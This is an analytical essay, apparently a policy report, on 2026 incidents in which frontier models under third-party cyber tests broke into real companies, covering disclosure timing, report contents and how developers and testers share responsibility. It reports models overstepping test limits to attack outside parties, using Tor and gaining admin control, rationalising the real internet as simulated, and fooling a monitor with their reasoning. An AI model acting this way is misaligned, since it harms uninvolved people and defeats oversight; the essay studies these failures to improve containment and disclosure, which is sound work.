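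Some of the criticism was less fair. Irregular wrote twice in its post that the affected third parties had been notified, though not by whom or when, yet The Record reported that Irregular had not said whether anyone had notified them. Woodward also saw a contradiction between Irregular's claim that the disclosures concerned one underlying issue and its later reference to "many different recent incidents by multiple organizations". That phrase may well include the incidents at AISI and Hugging Face, which did not involve Irregular's environments.

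Irregular gave reasons for several of the gaps. Its audit was not finished, and it had waited for its customers to comment first. Since they had already described the incidents, it thought it could add most by concentrating on its own environments. It did not single out a model because the target was so poorly secured that most leading models could have broken in. It also argued that organisations should share transcripts only under a framework set up in advance.

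These are reasonable grounds for leaving out customers' names and transcripts. They also explain the missing total, because the number itself would have revealed something, but they don't explain the missing dates.

### The client that had not spoken

On 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported the story, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during a capture-the-flag test run by Irregular. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, wrote that the fictional target again shared its name with a real company. Gemini got into one company by guessing passwords and into the other two by using credentials it had found in a public repository.

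Irregular told Sabin that it had notified the "relevant labs" in late July. So it already knew about Google's incidents when it declined to answer The Record, and when it wrote that its post followed "public comments from all relevant customers". Google had not commented publicly by then. Later in the post, Irregular wrote more cautiously of giving "some of the relevant parties" time to finish their disclosures. It may have owed Google confidentiality and could hardly have named the company without permission. But a reader of the opening summary would reasonably have concluded that every affected client had come forward.

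Google had decided that the incidents did not need public disclosure. According to the Wall Street Journal passage quoted in Willison (2026), *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, it reasoned that the model had done the companies no harm and had ended each intrusion as soon as it determined that the company was real. Some facts support this decision. Google's security team had contacted the affected companies, Irregular had fixed the fault, and Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reported that Gemini had retrieved no information. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google learned of the break-ins only at the end of July, so it could not have warned anyone in May.

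Google's position is weak in that only Google judged its reasons. Gemini's decision to leave is more reassuring if the model would do so again. When Anthropic replayed the moment when its own research model had stopped, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. Google's confirmation included no comparable test.

The public count was also wrong in the meantime. The summer's disclosures added up to five incidents in Irregular's environments. Google's three and one more that Anthropic found in August bring the total to nine. The accounts are still hard to match up. Irregular's post mentioned a model that found publicly posted credentials for a site with a similar name, which sounds a little like Google's cases. The post gives no date or model name, so an outsider can't tell whether this incident is one of the nine.

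### Good and bad reasons to withhold

Organisations often have to leave details out, and the strongest reason is to protect the affected parties. Anthropic declined to name the companies its models had broken into, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and it withheld most of its transcripts for the same reason. These companies had not agreed to take part, and naming one that has weak passwords could attract other attackers before it has changed them. In the name-clash case, Anthropic and Irregular also have to keep the fictional company's name secret, because it would identify the real one.

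An organisation can hide identities and still publish plenty of detail. In the parts of AISI's technical report that Willison reproduces, AISI replaced people and accounts with labels such as "PERSON_C" but still gave a timeline of the worst run, which covered more than 34 hours. Small details can also be useful without identifying anybody. Anthropic said in September that Opus 4.7 had found odd accounts inside the real company's system, including one under "ctf@example.com", and that it suspected other AI models had left them there. Another developer could search its own records for that address.

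An unfinished investigation is a reason to delay conclusions about a model's motives, but not to withhold established facts such as what the logs record. Anthropic's July post is a good test of this because the company published it so quickly. Anthropic later withdrew its interpretation of what the models had believed, and said in September that its wish to disclose promptly had limited the early analysis. The post's description of the open connection and its list of each model's actions held up, but its list of incidents and its account of the damage proved incomplete.

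Reports published early are likely to need corrections. On 10 September, Anthropic noted two mistakes in its follow-up. The harmful package had stayed on PyPI for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the research model had got into only one neighbouring system, not several. Anthropic dated the note and described the old wording, so anyone who had relied on the earlier version could see what had changed.

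The third reason, that details might help attackers, is weaker in most of these cases. The models mainly used basic methods that attackers already know, so there is little left to protect once the owner has fixed the weakness. The reason is stronger for a previously unknown flaw in a widely used product, because every user is exposed until the maker issues a fix. In the Hugging Face case, the software company JFrog updated the product that OpenAI's models had exploited, and credited OpenAI staff in the release notes with finding eight flaws. Hugging Face, the affected party, published a highly detailed technical timeline. Willison links to both. The full account could be published because JFrog had a fix and Hugging Face had chosen to disclose what happened.

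### What became of the promises

Anthropic had promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI run within a week of its July post, but did not do so until September. It released a long assessment of the models' behaviour at the same time. By Anthropic's count, the model's reasoning clearly acknowledged signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. Outsiders can now check that figure against the transcript. For the other incidents, Anthropic published only short excerpts.

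As of early December, Meta did not seem to have published its retrospective. SiliconANGLE reported in August that Meta was still investigating and planned to release more information when it finished.

Some organisations did more than their first accounts suggested. At the end of August, Anthropic reported that it had built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment, ends the run and alerts a person. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular had cut off all internet access for the models it tests and would not restore it until it had a new process for containing them. If this is right, Irregular's own post omitted its most concrete remedy, the one measure that would have answered some of its critics.

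### Searching and finding nothing

Irregular's other clients could have helped by saying publicly that they had searched their records and found no incidents, but none is known to have done so. Google could not have truthfully said this because it knew of three incidents.

Announcing that a search found nothing is useful because a developer's silence can mean that it never looked, that it looked and found nothing, or that it found something and kept quiet. In August, Google had found something and kept quiet, and outsiders had no way to tell. If other clients had announced clean searches, Google's silence would have stood out.

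Reporting searches that found nothing also makes comparisons between companies fairer. If companies publish only the incidents they find, the one that searches hardest looks the most dangerous. Anthropic reported the most incidents of any developer that summer, but it had also described by far the largest search.

A negative result can also put an upper limit on how common a problem is. If a developer checks 100,000 independent runs and finds no break-ins, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 100,000, assuming the search would catch every break-in. If the search would catch only half, the limit doubles to about 6 in 100,000. A statement that a company "found nothing" is therefore of little use unless readers also know how many runs it searched, what it was looking for, and how good the search was at finding it.

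Anthropic's first search shows why the last of these matters, because the company noticed the gap in that search only while gathering records for METR. The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that the method works.

Automated searches can also miss incidents because of what a model writes in its reasoning. When Anthropic ran one of its standard monitors on the old transcripts, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI run, because it accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A developer that relies on this kind of monitor could honestly report that its search found nothing, even if it had missed the worst incident in its records.

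A report of a negative finding can also include near misses. In August, Anthropic reported on recent internal tests run inside its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. It found no case in which a model had broken out, but it did find that models had exploited set-up errors, none of which led to a break-in elsewhere. Other developers can learn more from an account of those errors than from a plain assurance that all was well. AISI said in August that it was auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. If it finds none, it should still report that result and any near misses.

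### Minimum contents of a useful report

Anthropic's and AISI's first accounts are the fullest of the five. They describe very different events, yet both contain:

- the number of runs searched or carried out, and the number in which something went wrong
- the names of the released models involved
- when the behaviour took place, at least roughly, and when the organisation discovered it
- the test set-up, including internet access, what the prompt said about it, and which safeguards were off
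- mistakes that the organisation itself had made
- what the models did to outsiders, and what harm the organisation had found so far
- which affected parties it had contacted
- what it still did not know
- planned changes, and the name of an outside reviewer it hoped to engage.

Including all this did not require either organisation to name a private victim or publish instructions for an attack. A tester with several clients could follow the same list by giving totals without naming them. Google's case suggests that a client hoping to stay silent may object even to that.

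Both accounts leave out who is responsible for the repairs and when they are due. The only firm deadline in any of the five accounts was for Anthropic's transcript, so readers could see when the company missed it. Meta gave no date for its promised retrospective, so readers can't tell whether it is overdue.

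## How soon to tell partners, affected parties and the public

Two of the 2026 incidents became public ten days after the models first acted against outside parties. OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. OpenAI noticed eight days later and published two days after that, on 21 July. At AISI, agents began acting outside the test on 25 July. The institute noticed three days later and published seven days after that, on 4 August. Better monitoring could have shortened OpenAI's delay by up to eight days, but AISI's by no more than three.

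### Five dates instead of one

Anyone judging how quickly an organisation responded needs at least five dates:

- the **event**, when the model acts against someone outside the test
- **detection**, when the developer or tester realises that this has happened
- **partner notice**, when whichever of them found out tells the other
- **notice to affected parties**
- **public disclosure**.

Headline writers tend to merge the time since an incident with the time since its discovery. The ten days in the Tom's Hardware headline *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* start from the intrusion. According to the technical report OpenAI released in August, the company told Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began but only one day after the alert that led OpenAI to it. A reader of the headline could easily think OpenAI had known for ten days and kept quiet.

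Google learned at the end of July that Gemini had broken into three companies during security tests in May, and it knowingly kept quiet for about seven weeks, until the first press report in September. That is much longer than any other developer is known to have waited. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026) put Google's silence at "months", which fits the roughly four months between the break-ins and the press report, but not the time Google knew about them.

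The main dates are as follows. "Not given" means that the organisation's first public account left the date out.

| Case | Event | Detection | Partner told | Affected parties told | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earliest of the three incidents | April | 24 July | 27 July | 27 July (two of three reached) | 30 July |
| OpenAI, Irregular's test | Not given | Not given | 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
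| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | 3 August (OpenAI) | By 4 August | 4 August |
| Meta | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | 5 August |
| Google | May | Late July | Late July | Not given | 18 September |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | No outside tester | 20 July | 21 July |

Four of the six cases have enough dates to work out the intervals:

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to partner notice | Detection to notice to affected parties | Detection to public disclosure |
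|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 85–114 days | 3 days | 3 days | 6 days |
| AISI | 3 days | 6 days | 7 days at most | 7 days |
| Google | 2–3 months | Irregular told Google | Unknown | About 7 weeks |
| Hugging Face | 8 days | No outside tester | 1 day | 2 days |

### Most of the delay came before detection

Anthropic's range is wide because the company gave only the month of its earliest incident. Even if that incident happened at the end of the month, it went unnoticed for 14 times as long as Anthropic then took to publish. Publishing on the day the company identified the incidents would have cut the total delay by only 5–7%.

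Anthropic began its search on Thursday 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and had identified the three incidents by Friday, though the evidence had been in its records since the spring. In August it discovered a fourth incident, which it dates to January, six to eight months earlier.

In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Katie Moussouris, whose company Luta Security helps businesses manage software flaws, said of the three labs that she was "taken aback by how long it took them to detect" such behaviour. Anthropic's dates support her criticism, and Anthropic itself says that checking every internet connection beforehand and watching the logs in real time, among other measures, would have helped.

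AISI did much better, though partly by luck. Its worst-behaved agent had used Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and this set off the institute's general security monitoring. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had ended every run within an hour. But AISI had no monitoring designed for the test itself, so an agent that used an ordinary connection might have continued longer.

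Detection is hard to date in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before the alert on 19 July. Its technical report lists several:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it was not allowed to, and saw agents leaving messages for one another.
- On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced this to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
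- On 5 July, after an internal software service had crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The right starting date depends on what is being judged. OpenAI could not have told Hugging Face about the intrusion until 20 July, when it connected its own models to the intrusion. 26 May is a fairer starting date for judging OpenAI's monitoring, and makes the gap 55 days instead of one.

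### When the affected company publishes first

Hugging Face was ahead of OpenAI for most of the incident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent and said the company did not know which model was behind it. By then Hugging Face had closed the flaws that let the agent in, replaced the affected credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. The company published the disclosure while it was still working out whether the intrusion had exposed any customer data.

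The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. When the alert came on 19 July, nothing yet linked it to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

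OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* raised the possibility that OpenAI would not have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. OpenAI's alert makes that less likely, but Hugging Face's evidence clearly helped OpenAI make the connection quickly.

OpenAI did not finish notifying people on 20 July. In an update eight days later, it reported that its models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and that it was still contacting service owners. An organisation can therefore tell the main affected party within a day while others wait a week or more. The full technical report came out on 26 August, 36 days after the first disclosure.

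### When the press publishes first

Meta commented publicly only after The Information published its story on Wednesday 5 August. Meta's statement followed later that day, according to a Reuters report carried by The News. Osmonbekov dates the story to Thursday, but the letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office cites Reuters and Guardian articles from Wednesday.

It isn't clear how long Meta had known. Irregular notified the "relevant labs" in late July and told OpenAI on the 29th, so Meta had probably known for about a week. The senator asked for a time-stamped history of the incident by 7 September, including when Meta detected it and when it told the affected organisation.

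Meta seems to have published the retrospective it promised. In *This Week In AI Docs*, a newsletter issue dated 16 September, Ball (2026) complained in the headline that Meta had devoted "fifteen words" to the website its model breached. If the headline refers to the retrospective, Meta published it within six weeks of the statement and said very little in it about the affected party.

A week of silence is not unusual. OpenAI published six days after hearing from Irregular, and Anthropic six days after finding its incidents. But both published without a press report forcing them to, which showed they were willing to disclose. Nobody can tell whether Meta would have come forward that week, or at all. Google had already decided not to disclose when The Wall Street Journal ran its story.

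### The case for speed

People who want faster disclosure argue that it lets affected parties limit the damage, lets other organisations check their own tests, and gives the public a record it can trust. The 2026 cases support some of these claims more than others.

Limiting damage is the most urgent reason to tell an affected party that has noticed nothing. The first two companies that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so they had no reason to replace stolen credentials until Anthropic told them. Anthropic took three days to do so, including a weekend. The Hugging Face intrusion also took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. A developer that discovers other people's passwords in its transcripts needs a similar arrangement for warning the owners.

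Fast notice has limits, however. The earliest break-in was about three months old when Anthropic called, so any harm that a warning could have prevented may already have happened. In the PyPI case, the harmful package was online for roughly an hour before PyPI's own security systems removed it, so a warning could hardly have arrived before other systems installed it. Reaching those affected can also take time. Anthropic still had not reached the third company when it published, although by September it had notified everyone affected.

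Telling an affected party who attacked it is worthwhile even after the attack is over. Hugging Face had already contained its intrusion, but until OpenAI came forward, it had to assume that a hostile group held its data. Hugging Face's chief executive then said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent.

The benefit of disclosure to other developers and testers has the strongest evidence. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic's search on the 23rd. Anthropic told Irregular on the 27th, and Irregular told OpenAI about the incident in its own tests on the 29th. Google heard at about the same time. In little more than a week, one public post had led to the discovery of break-ins, some of them months old, involving at least three developers' models.

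An even earlier warning might have helped AISI. On 25 July, two days after Anthropic had stopped its own cyber tests, AISI began a test that gave an Anthropic model open access to the internet. Anthropic's July account mentions notices to Irregular, the affected companies and PyPI, but none to its other testers. If Anthropic had told all its testers on 23 July why it was stopping, AISI might have paused. It might equally have gone ahead, since OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach had been public for four days, and AISI had opened its connection on purpose, so a warning about accidental connections may not have seemed relevant.

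Public trust is the weakest of the three reasons for speed, because a quick account can also create confusion. OpenAI published two days after its alert. The Record pointed out that OpenAI had not said what data its models accessed or for how long, and that Hugging Face had described a "materially different" route into its systems. The two accounts seemed to conflict for several weeks, but they were compatible: the agents had used exposed credentials to upload the harmful dataset that Hugging Face had described. Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July AI executives were demanding more detail and OpenAI would not say when it would provide it. Publishing early had not satisfied the critics, but they could have held OpenAI to a date for its next update if it had set one.

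### The case for delay

Organisations that delay disclosure usually want to repair the fault, protect the affected parties or get the explanation right. These are all better reasons to delay publication than to delay private notice.

An affected company can't repair a weakness it doesn't know about, which is a reason to tell it early. The need for repair can also justify a short wait before publishing. AISI used the week between the alert and publication partly to clean up with GitHub. The fault in Irregular's environments did not take long to fix either, and Irregular says it had resolved the problem before Anthropic's post on 30 July. If Google was waiting for a repair, it did not need to wait until September.

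Fixing the model's behaviour takes much longer than fixing a test environment. Anthropic built a simulated test with a similar fault, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still did so in about 30%. A company that waited until its models stopped behaving this way might never publish.

Affected parties need a private warning before the news breaks. Once they know, delaying publication does little to protect them, because leaving out their names works equally well whenever the account is published. When a developer can't reach an affected party, it faces a difficult choice between publishing and waiting. Anthropic published while it was still looking for the third company. I think most affected parties would accept that choice, because waiting would have kept other developers from checking their own records.

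The best-supported reason to delay disclosure is the risk of a wrong diagnosis. Anthropic withdrew part of its July explanation in September, and on 19 July OpenAI did not yet know enough to tell Hugging Face anything useful. But OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what had happened by comparing credentials before either had a full explanation. OpenAI needed the evidence from that comparison to be certain, and would not have had it if it had waited.

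AISI was slower to tell a developer. It spent the week after the alert reviewing all 122 runs and preparing a technical report, and OpenAI heard about the incident only on the sixth day. OpenAI then had one day to prepare its own account, and had lost most of a week in which it could have looked for similar behaviour elsewhere. The delay seems to have done little harm, since AISI had already shut everything down.

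Waiting for partners can delay disclosure further. According to The Record's account of its post, Irregular published on 14 August, 18 days after Anthropic had contacted it. Irregular wanted its customers to speak first. If testers always waited for their slowest client, Irregular could have had to stay silent until 18 September because of Google.

### How software companies handle the same problem

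Security researchers have argued about similar questions for decades, and many now follow coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a product tells its maker privately, and the two agree on when to publish it, usually after a fix is ready. If the maker stalls, the finder can publish anyway. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, adopted a standard deadline of 90 days, with seven days for flaws that attackers were already using.

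The Hugging Face incident included a disclosure of this kind. OpenAI reported one flaw to JFrog on 6 July, the day after its responders discovered the compromised service, and later reported others that its models had found. OpenAI left the product's name out of its public post on 21 July and named it on 28 July, the same day Willison linked to JFrog's corrected version. Withholding the name made sense until JFrog had a fix, but Hugging Face needed to hear from OpenAI at once, so a single deadline would not have suited both companies.

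Outside testing can borrow much from this practice. The people who can fix the problem hear first, everyone involved knows the publication date, and a deadline stops any one party from delaying indefinitely. Software companies have also dealt with flaws in components that many products share, which resemble a faulty test environment that several developers use. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposed independent body for AI incidents, with its own deadlines. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the SAFE draft includes a form of coordinated disclosure.

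The comparison fails when someone has already been harmed. A researcher who reports a software flaw has often found it before any attacker has, so a 90-day wait may harm nobody. In most of the 2026 cases, a model had already broken into someone's systems. The affected company had not agreed to take part in the test, and it can't negotiate a publication date until it knows about the incident.

The finder also has less power than an independent researcher, who can threaten to publish if the maker does nothing. That threat makes the deadline effective. A contractor that finds an incident may have signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer, which is also its customer. When a developer finds the incident in its own records, there may be no outsider who knows enough to set a deadline. In the cases of Meta and Google, journalists took on that role.

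Finally, the main reason for a 90-day wait does not apply here. A software maker needs time to write a fix and get it to every user, whereas a tester can disconnect a test environment in an hour. Legal deadlines aside, Project Zero's seven-day limit for flaws already under attack is a closer match, and Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI disclosed in about that time without any agreed rule. A seven-day limit on public disclosure, counted from the day a developer or tester learns of an incident, would have changed nothing for those three organisations but would have brought Google's disclosure forward by about six weeks.

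## How responsibility is divided between developer and tester

Someone has to be responsible for meeting a disclosure deadline, but when outsiders test a model, it isn't obvious who. The developer controls the model and the tester controls the machines around it, while the people a test might harm usually have no contract with either.

Developers and testers had discussed how to divide security work before the summer of 2026, but with a different danger in mind. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published in May by the British defence think tank RUSI, drew on 39 experts from AI companies, testers, government and elsewhere. It assigns technical, procedural and contractual safeguards to the developer, the tester or both. Its seven categories of risk, which include theft of the model, accidental leaks and stolen credentials,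 mostly concern what people might do to a developer's model or with it. None covers a model attacking an uninvolved party during a test, so the report left open who should warn that party afterwards.

### Eight separate duties

"Who was responsible?" is easier to answer one duty at a time.

| Duty | Best placed | Irregular's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the scope | Both, in writing | Target named, but no limit on where else the model could look | AISI listed permitted and forbidden systems but gave no rules for the open internet |
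| Isolating the environment | Tester, with a check by the developer | Irregular built it; neither side noticed the open connection | AISI shielded its own systems and left the internet open on purpose |
| Writing the prompt | Tester for facts about the set-up; developer for wording its model will follow | Anthropic wrote that the model was offline; Irregular describes instructions with the target's name and addresses | AISI, with errors in some runs |
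| Watching the runs | Tester for network traffic; developer for the model's output | Nobody caught the attacks live | AISI's general security monitoring, after three days |
| Stopping the runs | Either | Anthropic stopped its own tests; Irregular disabled the faulty one | AISI |
| Notifying affected parties | Whoever holds the fullest record | Anthropic and Google in their own cases; unclear for OpenAI and Meta | AISI, partly with GitHub |
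| Warning other developers | Tester | Irregular | AISI told OpenAI |
| Publishing | Each for what it controls | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, then Irregular, then Google | AISI and OpenAI on the same day |

The tester builds the test environment, so it is best placed to isolate it. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during tests is a matter of "basic control measures". That criticism applies mainly to Irregular. But Anthropic listed its own checks among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. A developer that hands over a model with its filters off also has good reason to find out where the model will run.

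Responsibility for the prompt is less obvious. Anthropic told its models they were offline, but it did not control the machines involved, and Irregular was in a much better position to know whether this was true. Anthropic now wants prompts to use instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if somebody has left the connection open, whereas a false claim gives the model a reason to treat the real internet as part of the simulation.

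Neither the tester nor the developer sees everything during a run. The tester can watch the traffic leaving its network. The developer can often see what the model writes, because testers usually send their requests to the model through the developer's API. Anthropic, for instance, already had the transcripts of its incidents. A tester may need the developer's help to see the model's reasoning. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol lists access to the model's raw reasoning among the things OpenAI provided.

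Either side can stop a test, so neither should have to ask the other first. Anthropic halted its cyber tests before notifying Irregular. AISI ended its runs and cut its own staff's access to the most capable models. In November 2026, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, published guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*. It advises organisations to rehearse emergency shutdowns and to use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly. It is written mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests, and it warns them not to rely solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model.

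Notifying affected parties is the duty that a developer and a tester are most likely to leave to each other. OpenAI and Irregular both reported that the affected parties in Irregular's tests had been notified, but neither said who notified them. This matters most in the name-clash case, where several developers' models attacked the same website. The website's owner would have received several partial accounts if each developer had reported only on its own model, and none if each had assumed that another would do it. Irregular was the only organisation that had dealt with all the developers involved, so it was best placed to give the owner a full list of intrusions.

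Affected people may also need to contact the tester. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which is voluntary US government guidance, recommends that organisations open a channel for reports from outsiders. Such a channel would help a company that has traced an attack to a tester. It would have helped the person who tried the harmful code in AISI's worst run less, because they had little way of knowing that a government institute was behind it.

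The American guidance applies to organisations that train models and to those that evaluate them. It defines an incident by the limits that "the operator" has placed on the model, and in an outside test both the developer and the tester could count as the operator. If both follow the guidance, both may call the affected party. That is better than neither calling, but they still need to agree on who will do it.

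### Where each organisation placed the fault

Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with its partner, acknowledged that both had missed chances to catch it, and promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A month later, Anthropic acknowledged that its security work that year had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", and that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In the same post, it said its internal security posture "was not a contributing factor" because the incidents took place in someone else's environment. That is defensible if "internal security" means only protecting Anthropic's own systems. But that definition excludes checking a partner's environment, which the rest of the post shows Anthropic had neglected.

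Meta attributed the error to Irregular. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* (2026) quotes Irregular's spokesperson, who told the BBC that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Irregular therefore agreed with Meta about the source of the fault, but its statement doesn't show what Meta had checked, what Meta's prompt contained, or who at Meta had approved the test. OpenAI also traced the open connection to Irregular's environment, but it promised to review its own handling of outside tests.

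Irregular accepted that its engineers had missed the name clash and that the internet access was unintentional. It called for clearer agreement with customers on each test's set-up. It was generous about those customers' models, writing that the incident revealed nothing "particularly notable about the capabilities or behavior of any specific AI model". A contractor is in a poor position to point out faults in a paying customer's model. The target's weak security explains why the attacks succeeded, but not why a model would carry on after concluding that the company was real. By the end of August, Anthropic had itself named two faults in its models' behaviour: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

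AISI pointed to its own choices, including open internet access, gaps in the prompt and the lack of monitoring built for the test. It could hardly have done otherwise, because it had built the range, written the prompt and run the test itself. Out-Law, a legal news service run by Pinsent Masons, noted that the institute's technical report listed five possible contributing factors. One was that AISI had disabled safeguards built by Anthropic and OpenAI, which it could do only because the developers trusted it to do so. AISI did not assign any of the responsibility to them.

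AISI also described the changes it made, so readers can compare them with what it had admitted. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring, and reassessed how it designs tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October.

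The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blamed the "evaluation supply chain". All four incidents Anthropic found, including one in January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in tests built by the same partner. This is a fair explanation of the open connection, but it can't fully explain the incidents, because Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in AISI's test, which had a different builder and was connected deliberately. Only the developer can fix the model, so changing contractors would not have been enough.

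### Blameless postmortems

Anthropic described its approach to the fixes as consistent with a "blameless postmortem culture". Engineers who run large online services commonly use blameless postmortems to find the causes of a failure without looking for a culprit. They start by assuming that the people involved acted reasonably given what they knew, and ask why an ordinary mistake could do so much damage.

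The main argument for this is that an engineer who expects to lose her job for leaving a connection open has a strong reason not to mention it, and her colleagues may then repeat the mistake. In the name-clash case, it is more useful to ask why the only safeguards against a simulated attack becoming real were one imperfect name check and one connection setting. Learning who chose the company's name would help very little.

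The obvious objection is that an inquiry without culprits can also hide who has to pay and who has to change. This is less of a problem inside a single company, which bears the cost whichever employee made the mistake and can order any repair it likes. An outside test involves at least two companies. Somebody has to cover the affected party's costs, and if the developer and the tester both say that many factors contributed, each can leave the bill to the other. (Who is liable in law is a separate question.)

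"Misunderstanding" has the same weakness. It could mean that Irregular never told Anthropic the connection was on, that Anthropic never asked, or that the two used the same word for different set-ups. Each possibility would require a different organisation to change its procedures.

Anthropic's promise partly answers the objection, because treating the fixes as its own responsibility let it start work without first settling an argument with Irregular. But promising to act "as if" it were responsible is not an admission of fault, and the promise did not cover the affected companies' costs.

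A report can make clear what each organisation did without identifying individuals. It could say, for example, that the tester was supposed to confirm that the environment was offline and that the developer accepted the confirmation without checking. Readers would then know which two procedures had to change. Blameless reporting is meant to get frightened employees to talk, and that is a much weaker reason for a company to be vague about its own part. The company's lawyers may still object to such a plain statement, since a claimant could quote it.

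### One contractor, several competitors

When a contractor has several clients, an incident involving one is a warning to the others, and the contractor may be the only organisation that knows who those other clients are. But it may have learned of the incident from one client's confidential records of an unreleased model, which it can't simply forward to that client's competitors.

Testers deliberately restrict how this kind of information is shared. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the model by codename. This is a sensible defence against leaks, but it could also mean that a researcher who finds a fault in a shared tool does not know which colleagues are using it, or for which developers. A tester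 with these restrictions needs someone who can see information across all its projects and has the authority to warn every client.

Warning other clients need not conflict much with confidentiality, because most of a useful warning concerns the tester's own equipment. Irregular could tell a client that Irregular's test environment had been online, give the dates and the real domain, and ask the client to search its own transcripts, without revealing what another developer's model wrote or which developer found the problem. The clause OpenAI has published covers the outputs of its unreleased models and work produced with them. On a plain reading, it does not cover the fact that a tester left its own network open. Because there are so few large developers, the client might guess whose model was involved, but it would learn little about what that model could do.

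Irregular passed on the warning privately within days of hearing from Anthropic. There is little sign that confidentiality delayed that warning, and confidentiality can't explain the months before, when Irregular did not know about the fault. It had a greater effect on what the public was told. ITPro noted in August that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer, but the break-ins by Google's model stayed private until September.

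Irregular also had commercial reasons for discretion. Whenever it warned a customer, it was telling them that the test they had paid for was faulty, and publishing a total would have told prospective customers too. Outsiders can't tell how much of its discretion came from this motive and how much from a duty of confidence. Contracts could make the question less important if every client agreed, before a test began, that the tester must tell the other clients about any fault in an environment they share, without identifying whose run exposed it. Irregular itself has asked for clearer ways of coordinating across organisations.

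AISI also tests competing developers' models, sometimes in the same exercise. It named both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas OpenAI's post on the same events referred only to "another lab". But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to compel access, so it relies on the companies' goodwill. ITPro has since carried a report that Anthropic, for the first time, withheld a model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI's pre-release testing. That decision may have had nothing to do with the August disclosure. Still, any tester in AISI's position has to consider whether a frank report will lose it access to future models.

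### Who should speak first

Irregular waited for its customers to disclose first, and a tester can have legitimate reasons to wait. The developer knows more about the model. It may also have a contractual right to review what the tester publishes, and it may stop sharing records with a tester that announces incidents before the developer does.

But the customers' accounts were largely about Irregular's mistake. For about two weeks, the public learned about the faulty environment mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which all had an interest in stressing the contractor's part in it. During that time, Irregular stressed to reporters that there had been no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Because it waited to give a detailed explanation, people trying to learn from the incident heard its defence first, when they needed the explanation more.

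AISI and OpenAI found a better arrangement. They published on the same day. AISI explained the test, and OpenAI described what its own model had done and linked to AISI's account, so readers could compare the two. AISI gave OpenAI too little notice, but an earlier call would have fixed that.

This suggests that the tester should report on the environment and the developer on the model, with both aiming to publish on the same day. If one isn't ready, the other can publish its own part without the partner's confidential details. Irregular could then have said at the end of July that one of its test environments had been online by mistake, how many customers this had affected, and that it had told all of them. It would not have named Google, but readers would have known that an affected customer had not yet come forward.

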